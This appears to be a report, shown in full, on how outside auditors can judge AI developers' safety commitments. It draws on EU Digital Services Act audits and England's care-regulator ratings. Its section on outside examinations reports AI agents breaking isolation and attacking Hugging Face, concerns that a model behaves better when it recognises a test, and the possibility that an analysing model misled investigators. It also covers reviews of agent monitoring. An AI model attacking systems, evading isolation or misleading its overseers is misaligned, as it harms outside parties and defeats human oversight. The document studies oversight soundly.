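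An audit's level is how closely the auditor looked, and its coverage is how much of the company the auditor looked at. An auditor could examine all 40 commitments superficially or 10 of them thoroughly, and neither is always better. A single label such as "level 2 audit" would hide this difference, so the report should give the level and the coverage separately.

### Four ways a part can mislead about the whole

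The "abstraction errors" that Brundage and colleagues warn about come in four kinds, all of which can occur even when every individual finding is correct.

An auditor may find that a developer's main public product is well controlled and miss a riskier system elsewhere. The developer may run many versions of a model, including early builds for partners, versions adapted for one customer, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Selecting commitments at random doesn't prevent this mistake. If the auditor selects a commitment to monitor misuse but checks only the public chatbot, the auditor could rate the commitment as met even though nobody monitors the internal tools.

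The same model can behave differently when the company changes the model's instructions, filters or tools. An auditor may test a version with strict filters, and the company may then loosen them or give the model access to the internet. At level 2, the auditor checks that the company deploys the same systems the auditor examined, which catches some of these differences.

Parts that are safe on their own can form an unsafe whole. A model that refuses a dangerous request in a single conversation may still cause harm when software connects many of its steps into a longer task. Good controls can also keep the risk low around a model with worrying tendencies. Checking more commitments one at a time won't reveal these effects, so the auditor has to test some of the safeguards together, under realistic conditions.

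An auditor that tests only the systems customers can reach may give a good security rating to a company whose model weights or training systems are exposed. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have stolen research from at least two frontier AI companies.

An auditor can reduce these errors by listing the developer's systems before it selects commitments, then deciding which systems each test will cover. In the running example, the developer has five main systems and 40 commitments, which makes up to 200 pairs of commitment and system to check. If the auditor examines 10 commitments on one system each, it covers 25% of the commitments but 5% of the pairs. Not every commitment applies to every system, so the share of relevant pairs covered would be somewhat higher than 5%, but it could still be far below 25%.

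### Audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The closest working model for AI audits is probably the European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on how online platforms handle illegal content, advertising and other risks. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) explains that the auditor checks whether the platform has met its legal duties and any voluntary commitments under the law's codes of conduct. AI developers have a similar mixture of legal duties and voluntary commitments.

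Under the European Commission's regulation, the auditor must reach a conclusion, with reasonable assurance, on every obligation and commitment. It has three choices:

- "positive" if the platform complied
- "positive with comments" if it complied but the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks the platform used
- "negative" if it did not comply

The auditor then gives one overall opinion on the platform's legal duties and a separate one on each voluntary code. A single negative conclusion makes the corresponding overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance, it must explain why.

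These audits are meant to be complete, because the contract must list every obligation and the auditor must assess them all. But the auditor may sample the evidence for each obligation. The platform can't interfere with the sampling, the sample must be representative, and the auditor must justify the sample's size and the sampling method in the report. Before starting, the auditor also sets a materiality threshold, the size of deviation it will tolerate. An auditor of an AI developer could do the same for deadlines. If the threshold were a week, the evaluations that Anthropic once finished three days late would pass.

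The results show that the overall conclusion depends heavily on the rule for combining individual conclusions. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two years of audits. KPMG sells audit services, so it has a financial interest in this market, but anyone can check its counts against the published reports.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published audit | 19 | 23 |
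| Overall opinion negative | 84% | 83% |
| No overall opinion | 11% | 9% |
| Conclusions on single obligations that were negative | 11% | 6% |

The share of negative conclusions on single obligations nearly halved, but the share of negative overall opinions hardly changed. This would be expected if a single failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Under that rule, a developer with an independent 6% chance of breaching each of 40 commitments would avoid a negative overall opinion only 8% of the time. Readers can't tell from such an opinion whether the developer had one minor failure or many serious ones, so they learn more from the individual conclusions.

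The auditors of Wikipedia and Stripchat, a pornography site, gave their opinions on whole articles of the law. To compare these audits with the others, KPMG applied each opinion to every obligation within the article, so one negative opinion could count several times. This may have exaggerated the change in Wikipedia's results, which went from no negative conclusions in 2024 to the highest share of any service in 2025.

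Auditors disagreed about what to do when they lacked evidence or certainty. In 2025, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because the Commission had so many open investigations into the two platforms. The auditor of X, formerly Twitter, gave a negative overall opinion for the same reason, although it reached no negative conclusion on any single obligation. This is hard to reconcile with the regulation, under which a negative opinion follows from at least one negative conclusion. Auditors of the retailer Zalando could not conclude on some obligations because they had too little evidence, which is closer to an ordinary scope limitation.

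An auditor may understandably decline to reach a conclusion during an investigation, since the Commission may be about to decide what the obligation requires. But this leaves gaps on the subjects readers probably care about most. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), from DSA Observatory, a research project at the University of Amsterdam, calls these gaps illegitimate. It also criticises the first reports for limited testing and shallow work on the broader risks platforms create.

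X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, had shown that an auditor could reach conclusions on subjects under investigation, and some of its findings were unfavourable. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X did not work towards carrying out FTI's recommendations and instead hired another firm, BDO. The following year's report had no negative conclusions on individual obligations. X may have improved, or the new auditor may have been more lenient, and the conclusions alone can't show which. An AI developer that picks and pays its own auditor could also switch firms after unfavourable findings, so an audit report should name the previous auditor and explain why the developer changed.

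The auditor's criteria are another weak point because, under the regulation, the auditor bases them on the benchmarks that the platform itself uses to monitor compliance. If those benchmarks are too easy, the platform can receive a "positive with comments" verdict, with the criticism only in the comments. Readers of an AI audit who looked only at the verdicts could easily miss similar criticism.

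Voluntary commitments are also the newest part of these audits, which have covered them less consistently than the legal duties. According to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*, seven large platforms had signed a code on illegal hate speech that became part of the audits in 2025. Five included results for it in that year's reports, TikTok had not yet done so, and X did not report on individual commitments. An overall opinion on legal duties would not have revealed these gaps, which is a good reason to give each set of voluntary commitments its own opinion.

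### Two conclusions from the same evidence

Suppose the auditor in the running example selects 12 of the 40 commitments, made up of two core commitments, five chosen based on risk, and five drawn at random from the remaining 33. The developer refuses access to two of the risk-based commitments, so the auditor examines 10. The developer met both core commitments, two of the three risk-based commitments the auditor examined, and four of the five random ones.

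The auditor could justify this conclusion:

> We do not express an opinion on whether the developer kept its 40 safety commitments as a whole. We examined 10 of them for the year to 30 September 2026 and conclude with reasonable assurance that the developer met eight and breached two. It skipped a capability forecast after one release and published a risk report five weeks late. The eight include both core commitments, on the security of model weights and the approval of releases. The developer refused to give us evidence on two more commitments, on the internal use of unreleased models and complaints from staff, so we reach no conclusion on those. A breach of either could be serious. We did not select the other 28 for examination. We drew five commitments at random from a group of 33, and the developer met four of the five. From this we can say with 95% confidence that it breached at most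 20 of the 33.

The following conclusion, based on the same evidence, overreaches:

> Our independent audit confirms that the developer meets 80% of its safety commitments. We found no evidence of problems in the areas we did not review. The developer has strong safety practices, and customers can use its models with confidence.

The 80% figure describes the 10 examined commitments, but the first sentence is about all 40. The random draw also produced a rate of 80%, but the developer could have breached more than half of the 33 commitments in the draw. The second sentence is true but uninformative, since the auditor couldn't find problems in areas it didn't review. The third sentence doesn't follow, because keeping weak commitments doesn't make a developer safe. The conclusion also omits both refusals, one of which concerns systems that no customer or outside tester can see.

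The justified conclusion may disappoint a developer that paid a million dollars for the audit, but it gives customers useful facts, including that the developer met both core commitments and would not let the auditor see how it uses unreleased models. To get a stronger conclusion next year, the developer can provide the missing evidence and pay for a larger random sample.

### What a report must state about coverage

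Readers can check whether a conclusion overreaches only if the report tells them what the auditor covered. It should state:

1. The full list of commitments, the dates of the documents they come from, and how the auditor counted them.
2. How many the auditor examined in this period, by number and, if the rating uses weights, by weight.
3. How it selected each one, and how many commitments were in any random draw.
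4. Which controls it tested for each commitment, out of how many, and on which systems and configurations.
5. Why it did not examine each of the others, with every refusal named and the developer's reason given.
6. The level of assurance, and what the auditor accepted on the company's word.
7. The period that the findings cover, and what kinds of change would put them in doubt.
8. Any carried-forward ratings, shown separately from the new results.

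The Digital Services Act regulation already requires some of this disclosure, including the list of obligations and a justification of each sample. But KPMG found that platforms' audit reports were inconsistent in describing how the auditor tested each obligation. Some didn't state an overall opinion, so KPMG had to infer one from the individual opinions.

Most readers will see only a summary, because Brundage and colleagues expect auditors to give the full report to the company's board and publish a shortened or redacted version. Little of the information on coverage is secret; an auditor can usually say that it tested three of 17 groups of security measures without describing any of them. The public summary should therefore include all eight items, with redactions only where a detail would help an attacker. Any overall score or verdict should appear next to the number of commitments it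 is based on, since a developer is likely to quote the score without the rest of the page.

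## What outsiders have examined inside AI developers so far

Outsiders with non-public access to AI developers have examined particular claims, systems and events. METR has done much of this work, some of it with Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit. No published examination of an AI developer looks much like the running example, in which an auditor works through 10 of 40 commitments.

| Subject | When | People | Developer's control over the published text | Conclusion |
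|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 pose little sabotage risk | 20 August to 28 October 2025 | A small team | Review before publication, which changed nothing | Agreed |
| The same case for Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February to 4 March 2026 | A small team | Redaction and a veto; one passage reworded | Agreed, with several weak steps |
| Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 poses little risk by automating research | 6 March to 27 April 2026 | A small team | Redaction and a veto; no changes | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
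| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Six days on site, 29 July to 16 August 2026 | Three | Redaction of non-public information | An account of events, with no verdict |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Two | Redaction, which the reviewers could not independently disclose | Gaps in coverage |

METR lives mainly on donations and has taken no funding from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models.

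### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In the first three cases, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that a risk was low, and METR judged the argument. It rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns the risk that a model acts on its own aims in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review, some test data and answers to a checklist of assumptions. One assumption was that training had not pushed the model to make its written reasoning look harmless. Such pressure could teach a model to leave out signs of bad intent. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure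 may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR wanted to test the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. It found no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview is weak evidence. METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much it had scaled up training between models.

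In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR assessed 15 claims about Opus 4.6 and agreed or mostly agreed with 14, although it found significant problems in the reasoning behind eight. METR was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from Anthropic's tests, and worried that the model might behave better when it recognised a test. METR said it was more confident in its overall conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who reports before a release wouldn't have that evidence.

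The third review shows how much a one-word verdict can leave out. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the key question, employees estimated the probability that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest option was "<50%", so all 16 could have thought the chance was 40% and still have given the most reassuring answer.

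Five of the employees initially gave a less reassuring answer. Anthropic went back to those five, and four then chose the lowest option. The fifth never directly answered, but Anthropic still wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR considered that statement inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct the report. It also noted that going back only to the employees with worrying answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received.

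METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and the model's months in public use. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. A rating that recorded only "agree" would give Anthropic full credit for a claim it had not established, so a rating should show separately whether the claim is right and whether the developer had good grounds for it.

The scope was also narrow. METR did not review the same report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, fields in which it says it lacks expertise.

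METR published two versions of each of the two 2026 reviews, one based on Anthropic's original text and one that accounted for corrections. The second version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage review dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. Auditors of safety commitments should also publish both versions, because a developer that fixes a fault during an audit deserves credit, but readers also need to know that the fault existed when the audit began.

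Anthropic's right to veto both reviews is harder to assess. Anthropic let METR publish criticism, but a vetoed review isn't published, so readers can't tell from published reviews how often developers use a veto. Anthropic also let METR say throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would have been conspicuous. METR wants future agreements to give the company a right to redact but no general veto.

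### Two examinations at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and one from Redwood investigated and reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it. By the end, they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, were communicating, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

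The investigators set out to answer seven factual questions, such as which models took part and whether they tried to conceal their actions. None was about whether OpenAI had kept a safety commitment. OpenAI set the dates in scope, which ended on 13 July, before agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The scope also excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident and its planned fixes, the subjects closest to what a compliance auditor would examine. An auditor could use the findings to decide which of OpenAI's commitments to examine first, but the findings don't establish whether OpenAI kept any of them.

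OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the outline of the engagement. It limited direct quotations from the models' reasoning to thirty, whereas the private report had over a hundred. METR also made changes to emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. METR admits it knew while drafting that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism.

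The second examination concerned the system OpenAI uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks. The researchers could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They found gaps in the system's coverage. OpenAI was widening its monitoring during the review, and it says it has since fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards. The reviewers have not verified the fixes.

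OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. The findings described the system as it had been three months before that date. The reviewers could not independently disclose redactions, so if the summary doesn't mention part of the system, readers can't tell whether the reviewers found no problem there, didn't examine it, or had to leave it out.

In March, METR (2026) reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and found several vulnerabilities, but none that severely undermined Anthropic's main claims.

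### The compliance reviews that companies promised

Homewood and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic and G42 had both committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their own frameworks. No developer appears to have published a completed review of this kind by December 2026.

This doesn't show that Anthropic broke its promise, because it has not committed to publishing its yearly review or even announcing it. The May version of its public log of policy changes mentions no completed review, though Anthropic may have received one privately. Even less information is available about G42. An auditor with access could settle the question quickly by asking each company for the contract and the report. Anthropic could meet the least demanding form of disclosure that Homewood and colleagues suggest by publishing one sentence acknowledging that a review took place.

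The nearest public equivalent is Anthropic's review of its own first year under the policy, in which it found four lapses. Besides the late evaluations and the missing test techniques, Anthropic had replaced some of the test tasks named in its policy without updating the policy, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to show the required safety margin. It addressed three of the four at least partly by changing the policy, for example by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. The longer interval may well be better, since Anthropic found that short deadlines led to rushed tests. But a company that judges its own lapses can excuse them by changing the rules it broke, whereas an outside reviewer would at least have judged the lapses against the old rules first.

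Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only when the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside researcher could not judge the conclusions. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governing body separate from Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review at any time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) wrote that the Trust had not requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

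A required review would give the reviewer more freedom than METR had. Anthropic promises not to restrict what reviewers publish, apart from confidential information, and it would share everything the law allows. But it would ask reviewers for comments within 30 days. METR's two reviews in 2026 took 21 and 52 days, and the 52-day review covered only one section of a report.

### Which kinds of commitment outsiders have examined

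Government institutes have also examined developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, including attempts to bypass OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The American institute also found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. Anthropic lists both institutes and METR among the organisations that have tested its models.

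The table below covers published work, and companies may have commissioned more in private.

| Kind of commitment | Examined by outsiders? | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | Often | Model tests by METR and the two government institutes |
| Safeguards against misuse | Sometimes | The institutes' work on OpenAI's biological safeguards |
| Assessing the risk from a model | Sometimes | METR's three reviews at Anthropic |
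| Monitoring AI agents inside the company | Rarely | One exercise at OpenAI and one at Anthropic |
| Security of model weights | Rarely, and only indirectly | Certification of Anthropic's information security |
| Internal oversight and protection for whistleblowers | Rarely | METR asked Anthropic whether staff had reported breaches related to sabotage risk, and Anthropic said no |
| Running evaluations on time | No published case | |
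| Halting development or deployment | No published case | |
| Updating the framework as promised | No published case | |
| Keeping the framework as a whole | No published case | |

The certificate in the fifth row is for ISO 27001, a general standard for managing information security. It doesn't show whether a capable thief could copy the model weights.

Outsiders have mostly examined AI developers' models and the systems around them, and have spent much less time checking whether the companies follow their own procedures. Secrecy can't explain most of this gap, because an auditor can check many procedures from dated records without seeing model weights or training secrets. A likelier explanation is that the evaluators are mainly technical researchers who choose the questions they think matter most for safety. That is a sensible use of scarce experts, but the results can't be used to estimate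 what share of its commitments any developer keeps.

### How much the evaluators could cover

METR's website lists 27 technical staff, besides its leadership, policy and operations staff, and METR has worked with five companies on pilot risk assessments. Suppose each of the 12 developers with a safety framework had 40 commitments, or 480 in total. The review of OpenAI's monitoring took two researchers three weeks on one system, or six person-weeks. If every commitment took that long, examining all 480 would take 2,880 person-weeks. METR's technical staff can work 1,242 person-weeks a year, at 46 weeks each, so they would need about 2.3 years, doing nothing else. Examining 10 commitments at each developer would take 720 person-weeks, or 58% of their year.

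This calculation is rough. Many commitments would take far less than six person-weeks to examine, and METR is not the only evaluator, but METR also has its own research to do. Partial audits of every developer look possible with a modest increase in staff, while full annual audits would need a much larger field of evaluators.

AI can do some of the analysis. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so many transcripts that they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages. METR says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. But the agents overlooked a large amount of data for one draft chart and reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two main models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that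 it had misled the investigators. In its review of Opus 4.6, METR recommended that Anthropic use several different models for important checks and have people verify the results. Auditors should do the same, preferably including models from a company they are not auditing.

METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI on the Hugging Face investigation, which is as much as Brundage and colleagues expected an entire limited audit to cost. An evaluator that refuses fees may still depend on the company it is examining for computing power.

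### Why companies limit access, and what evaluators object to

Anthropic gives four main reasons for redacting its risk reports: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The Straits Times reports that AI companies also worry about on-site evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Third parties do sometimes cause security incidents. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though auditors probably caused few of them.

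The redactions that outsiders have been able to check were mostly reasonable. Anthropic removed five passages from its public report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. METR read all five and thought publishing them would have had some downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. Its main reservation was that Anthropic could have released some of the information in one passage with little downside.

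Evaluators object more to the terms of access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to its own risk teams' and the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that a company which reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, expects redaction decisions to be political and commercial.

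Chiodo goes too far here, since some security details would help an attacker. The arrangement for the Opus 4.6 sabotage review is better. METR read the unredacted report, told the public whether the redactions were justified, and could disclose any redactions Anthropic made to METR's review. OpenAI's terms for the monitoring review were worse, and METR and Redwood say they expect more transparency next time.

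The other objection is that evaluators who work alongside a company's staff may grow too fond of them to criticise them. Edwards called Amodei's plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", and Chiodo shares the worry, although he also insists that auditors need access to people above all. Both concerns are reasonable, but more access to staff raises the risk of capture. Short visits by changing teams would reduce that risk, but each new team would have to spend part of its time learning how the company works. Too little contact currently looks like the bigger problem, at least judging by METR's single interview in 2025.

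## Rules for carrying earlier ratings forward

Evaluators are too few to examine every commitment at every AI developer each year, so most company-wide ratings will depend partly on old findings. In the running example, an auditor examined 20 of the 40 commitments in an earlier year and found that the developer met 18 of those 20. The publisher of this year's rating must decide which of those results still count. Financial auditors and certifiers have long had rules for this. England's health regulator tried much looser rules in 2023 and is now replacing them.

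### Old evidence in financial audit and certification

Financial auditors often test a company's controls, such as a rule that two people must approve each large payment. Under *ISA 330*, the international standard on how auditors respond to risks, an auditor may sometimes rely on a test from a previous audit. The auditor must first find out whether the control has changed, and asking the company is not enough. India's version of the standard, which TaxGuru reproduces, requires the auditor to observe or inspect as well as ask.

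If a change affects the old evidence, the auditor has to test the control again this year. If nothing relevant has changed, it must still test the control at least every third audit. It also has to test some controls in every audit, so it can't do all the testing in one year and none in the next two. To rely on a control over a significant risk, the auditor must test it this year, however recent the last test was.

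Three audits is the maximum, and the auditor may have to retest a control sooner. To decide, the auditor considers how well the company monitors its own controls, what faults earlier audits found, whether the staff who operate the control have changed, and whether leaving the control unchanged is a risk because circumstances have changed. This last factor matters a lot for AI developers, because a filter that kept a 2024 model from helping with biological weapons may still work as designed but be inadequate for a more capable model. An auditor who checked only whether the filter had changed could carry forward a pass that no longer shows the filter is adequate.

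Ten examinations a year are too few to keep all 40 commitments within these limits. Suppose the auditor examines two core commitments every year because the risk is significant, and uses the other eight examinations for the rest. Over three audits, it covers 24 of the other 38, so at most 26 commitments have a usable result at any time. The remaining 14 have to count as unexamined. Keeping all 40 within the limits would take 15 examinations a year.

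Financial auditors also check a company's transactions and balances every year, so an old test of a control is only part of the evidence for a new opinion. A publisher that carries forward a rating on a safety commitment may have no new evidence about that commitment, so if anything it should be stricter than a financial auditor about reusing old results.

Certifiers of management systems use a longer cycle. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for these certifiers, a certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance visit at least once a year and a fuller audit before renewal. A surveillance visit covers less than a full audit. The certifier looks at complaints, the organisation's internal audits, the repair of earlier faults and any changes since last time. If the organisation won't allow the visits, the certifier suspends the certificate. An AI auditor could similarly check its carried-forward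 ratings with a short visit each year, and withdraw them if the developer refused.

### How the Care Quality Commission filled gaps with old ratings

The Care Quality Commission (CQC) regulates health and social care in England, including hospitals and care homes. It asks whether a service is safe, effective, caring, responsive and well led. It rates the service as outstanding, good, requires improvement or inadequate on each of these five "key questions", and combines the five ratings into an overall rating.

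CQC was already carrying ratings forward before 2023. DHSC's *Analysis of Care Quality Commission data on inspections, assessments and ratings* (2024) describes one case. In 2018 inspectors examined all eight services at Wythenshawe Hospital in Manchester, and CQC gave 39 ratings. In 2023 they returned to examine two key questions in one service, maternity, and lowered both ratings. CQC carried the other 37 forward. The hospital's overall rating fell from good to requires improvement and was dated 2023, although 95% of the ratings behind it dated from 2018. The problems in maternity were serious enough to deserve a warning, but the new overall rating gave surgical patients no new information about the hospital's surgeons.

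In late 2023 CQC began introducing a single framework for every kind of service, with 34 "quality statements" divided among the five key questions. Inspectors chose which statements to examine on each visit. CQC wanted to update ratings as evidence came in, without waiting for the next full inspection, and its *Responding to our consultation* records strong support for the idea. But in the first 980 assessments, inspectors examined an average of only 9.2 of the 34 statements.

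CQC's *How we will calculate the first scores* explains how the regulator scored statements it had not examined. Each took its score from the service's old rating for the key question it fell under: 4 for outstanding, 3 for good, 2 for requires improvement and 1 for inadequate. CQC published the date of the old assessment next to these scores.

CQC went further than reusing an old result by copying the rating for a whole area onto every statement in that area. A care home that once got "requires improvement" for safety because it had too few staff would also get a 2 for infection control, even if the earlier inspectors had found no problems there.

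CQC then added up the scores under each key question and divided the total by the maximum possible, as it explained in *How we reach a rating* (2024). A result of 39–62% meant "requires improvement", and 63–87% meant "good". But if any statement scored 1, a service in the "good" range could get no better than "requires improvement".

The "safe" key question has eight statements, so the maximum is 32. Suppose inspectors examine three of the eight.

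| Old rating for "safe" | Score for each of the 5 unexamined | Scores for the 3 examined | Total | New rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requires improvement | 2 | 3, 3, 3 | 19 (59%) | Requires improvement |
| Good | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 21 (66%) | Good |
| Good | 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 22 (69%) | Requires improvement, because of the cap |

In the first row, the service meets a good standard on everything the inspectors looked at but keeps its poor rating. In the second, the inspectors find shortfalls everywhere they look, but the service is still rated good. In both cases, the old scores outweigh the new ones. The cap works well in the third row, where it stops the old scores from hiding a serious problem.

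The same cap can hold down the rating of a service that has improved. If the old rating was inadequate, every unexamined statement scores 1. If inspectors found a good standard on seven of the eight statements, the total would be 22, but the one old score would still limit the rating to requires improvement. The published rule made no exception for scores CQC had carried forward.

### The 2024 reviews and what CQC has changed

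In the government-commissioned *Review into the operational effectiveness of the Care Quality Commission*, Dash (2024) criticised the "concerning use" of inspections from several years earlier to calculate current ratings, as quoted in The Independent. She also found that providers didn't understand the calculation.

Richards (2024), CQC's own reviewer, reported in *Review of CQC's single assessment framework and its implementation* that mixing old and new scores made some ratings impossible to raise even after a service had improved. But without the old scores, inspectors who had examined only a few statements couldn't rate the key question at all. CQC had also rated at least 96 services as good although they were breaching regulations, about 10% of assessments under the framework. Averaging probably caused many of these ratings, since a breach that scored 2 would not have triggered the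 cap.

Looking at fewer statements didn't save time. One staff member told Richards that "it takes longer to look at less", mainly because of the scoring and a poor computer system.

Richards recommended that CQC inspect and rate whole services at once, which would remove the need to combine old and new results. Failing that, he thought inspectors should examine every statement under one key question so that its rating would be reliable. He accepted that CQC might then inspect fewer services. Richards was chief inspector of hospitals from 2013 to 2017 and helped to build the system he wanted to restore, so he may have judged it too favourably. But anyone can use the published formula to check his objection to mixed scores.

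CQC has moved slowly towards his view. From December 2024, inspectors gave each quality statement one score based on their judgement, instead of scoring up to six categories of evidence. They still used old ratings for statements they had not examined. Under CQC's revised *How we reach a rating*, CQC withholds a percentage if inspectors have not examined every statement and there is "no previous rating" to base scores on.

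In October 2025 CQC proposed broader changes. Routine inspections would normally cover all five key questions every three to five years, and CQC would "minimise the mixing" of old and new evidence. The law firm Gordons objected, arguing in *The Care Quality Commission Consultation* (2025) that CQC shouldn't use evidence from earlier inspections at all. That would be fairer to services that have changed, but CQC would then have to leave a key question unrated whenever inspectors responded to an urgent concern in one area.

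The proposed four-year cycle would roughly halve the average age of CQC's ratings, provided that CQC kept to it. If CQC spread its inspections evenly over the cycle, ratings would range from new to nearly four years old, with an average of about two years. Another law firm, Bevan Brittan (2025), argued that the cycle was no real improvement because the average rating was already 4 years and 1 month old in January 2025, but this compares the current average age with the maximum age under the cycle.

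CQC confirmed the main changes in March 2026, in *Our initial response to our public consultation* (2026). It will abolish scoring, and inspectors will judge each key question directly after reviewing evidence across the whole of it. The full review matters more than the end of scoring because it leaves no unexamined part for an old rating to fill. Without it, inspectors using professional judgement could still rely on an old rating, and outsiders would have no scores from which to calculate its effect.

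None of this was in general use by the autumn. In *Our improvement plans for 2026*, CQC had promised final frameworks for that summer, but in late August it was still piloting drafts. It scheduled the final evaluation of the pilots for November, according to *Piloting, testing and evaluation of new assessment method* (2026). In *Rebuilding our regulatory approach and digital services*, CQC acknowledged that its ratings "may not reflect current performance". It had completed 9,646 assessments, ahead of its target, and was giving more priority to services with old ratings. In a survey of hospital leaders in The NHS Alliance's *CQC inspections are still not fit for purpose* (2026), 65% said the quality of inspections had stayed the same or worsened over the past year, and 30% had seen an improvement.

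An auditor of an AI developer could follow Richards's advice by examining one whole area at a time. If the 40 commitments fell into four areas of 10, the auditor could examine all of security this year and all of governance next year, and each area's rating would come from a single examination. But a lapse in another area could go unnoticed for three years, and the developer would soon learn the order. The auditor could also keep its mixture of core, risk-based and random commitments, as long as it never used an area's old rating to score individual commitments within that area.

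### A simple model of how confidence falls

An old pass is still evidence, but it gets weaker. A simple model shows roughly how fast. Suppose an auditor finds that a developer meets a commitment and is 95% confident of this. In each later quarter, there is a 5% chance that a commitment the developer is meeting lapses, and a 10% chance that the developer repairs one that has lapsed. If *p* is the probability that it meets the commitment now, the probability a quarter later is

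0.95*p* + 0.10(1 − *p*) = 0.10 + 0.85*p*

Starting from 95%, this gives 90.75% after one quarter and about 87% after two. The last column of the table applies the same figures to 12 commitments that lapse independently.

| Time since the examination | Chance that the developer meets one commitment | Chance that it meets all 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 54% |
| 1 year | 81% | 9% |
| 2 years | 74% | 3% |
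| 3 years | 71% | 2% |

After a commitment passes an examination, confidence that the developer still meets it falls quickly at first and then levels off at 67%, the long-run average at which lapses and repairs balance. By then the old pass provides no further information about that commitment. The extra confidence from the examination halves about every 13 months. Confidence that the developer meets *all* of its commitments falls much faster, because a single lapse makes that claim false.

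Findings of failure also become less reliable with age. If the auditor was 95% confident that the developer was in breach, there is a 34% chance that the developer meets the commitment after a year, and a 50% chance after two. Richards described this unfairness, in which a service that had improved couldn't escape its old rating.

In the running example, reusing the 20 old results gave the developer 26 out of 30, or 87%. If those results are a year old, the model predicts that the developer now meets about 15 of the 20, down from 18. Adding the 8 from this year gives about 23 out of 30, or 78%.

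All of the inputs are assumptions, including the initial 95%, which depends on how thorough the audit was. The lapse rate matters most. With the same repair rate, confidence after a year is 93% if the chance of a lapse is 1% per quarter, and 57% if it is 15%. Estimating these rates would take repeated audits of the same commitments. Nobody has published such audits for an AI developer, though other fields have records of how long their ratings remained accurate.

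The assumption that commitments lapse independently is also doubtful, because a reorganisation or a rushed release could break several at once. If all 12 always lapsed and recovered together, the chance that the developer meets all of them after a year would be 81%, so the true figure is probably between 9% and 81%. The expected number that it meets is about 10 of the 12 either way. The model also assumes that lapses are equally likely in every quarter, but a safeguard may work for a year and then fail in the week of a new release.

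### When a carried-forward rating should end

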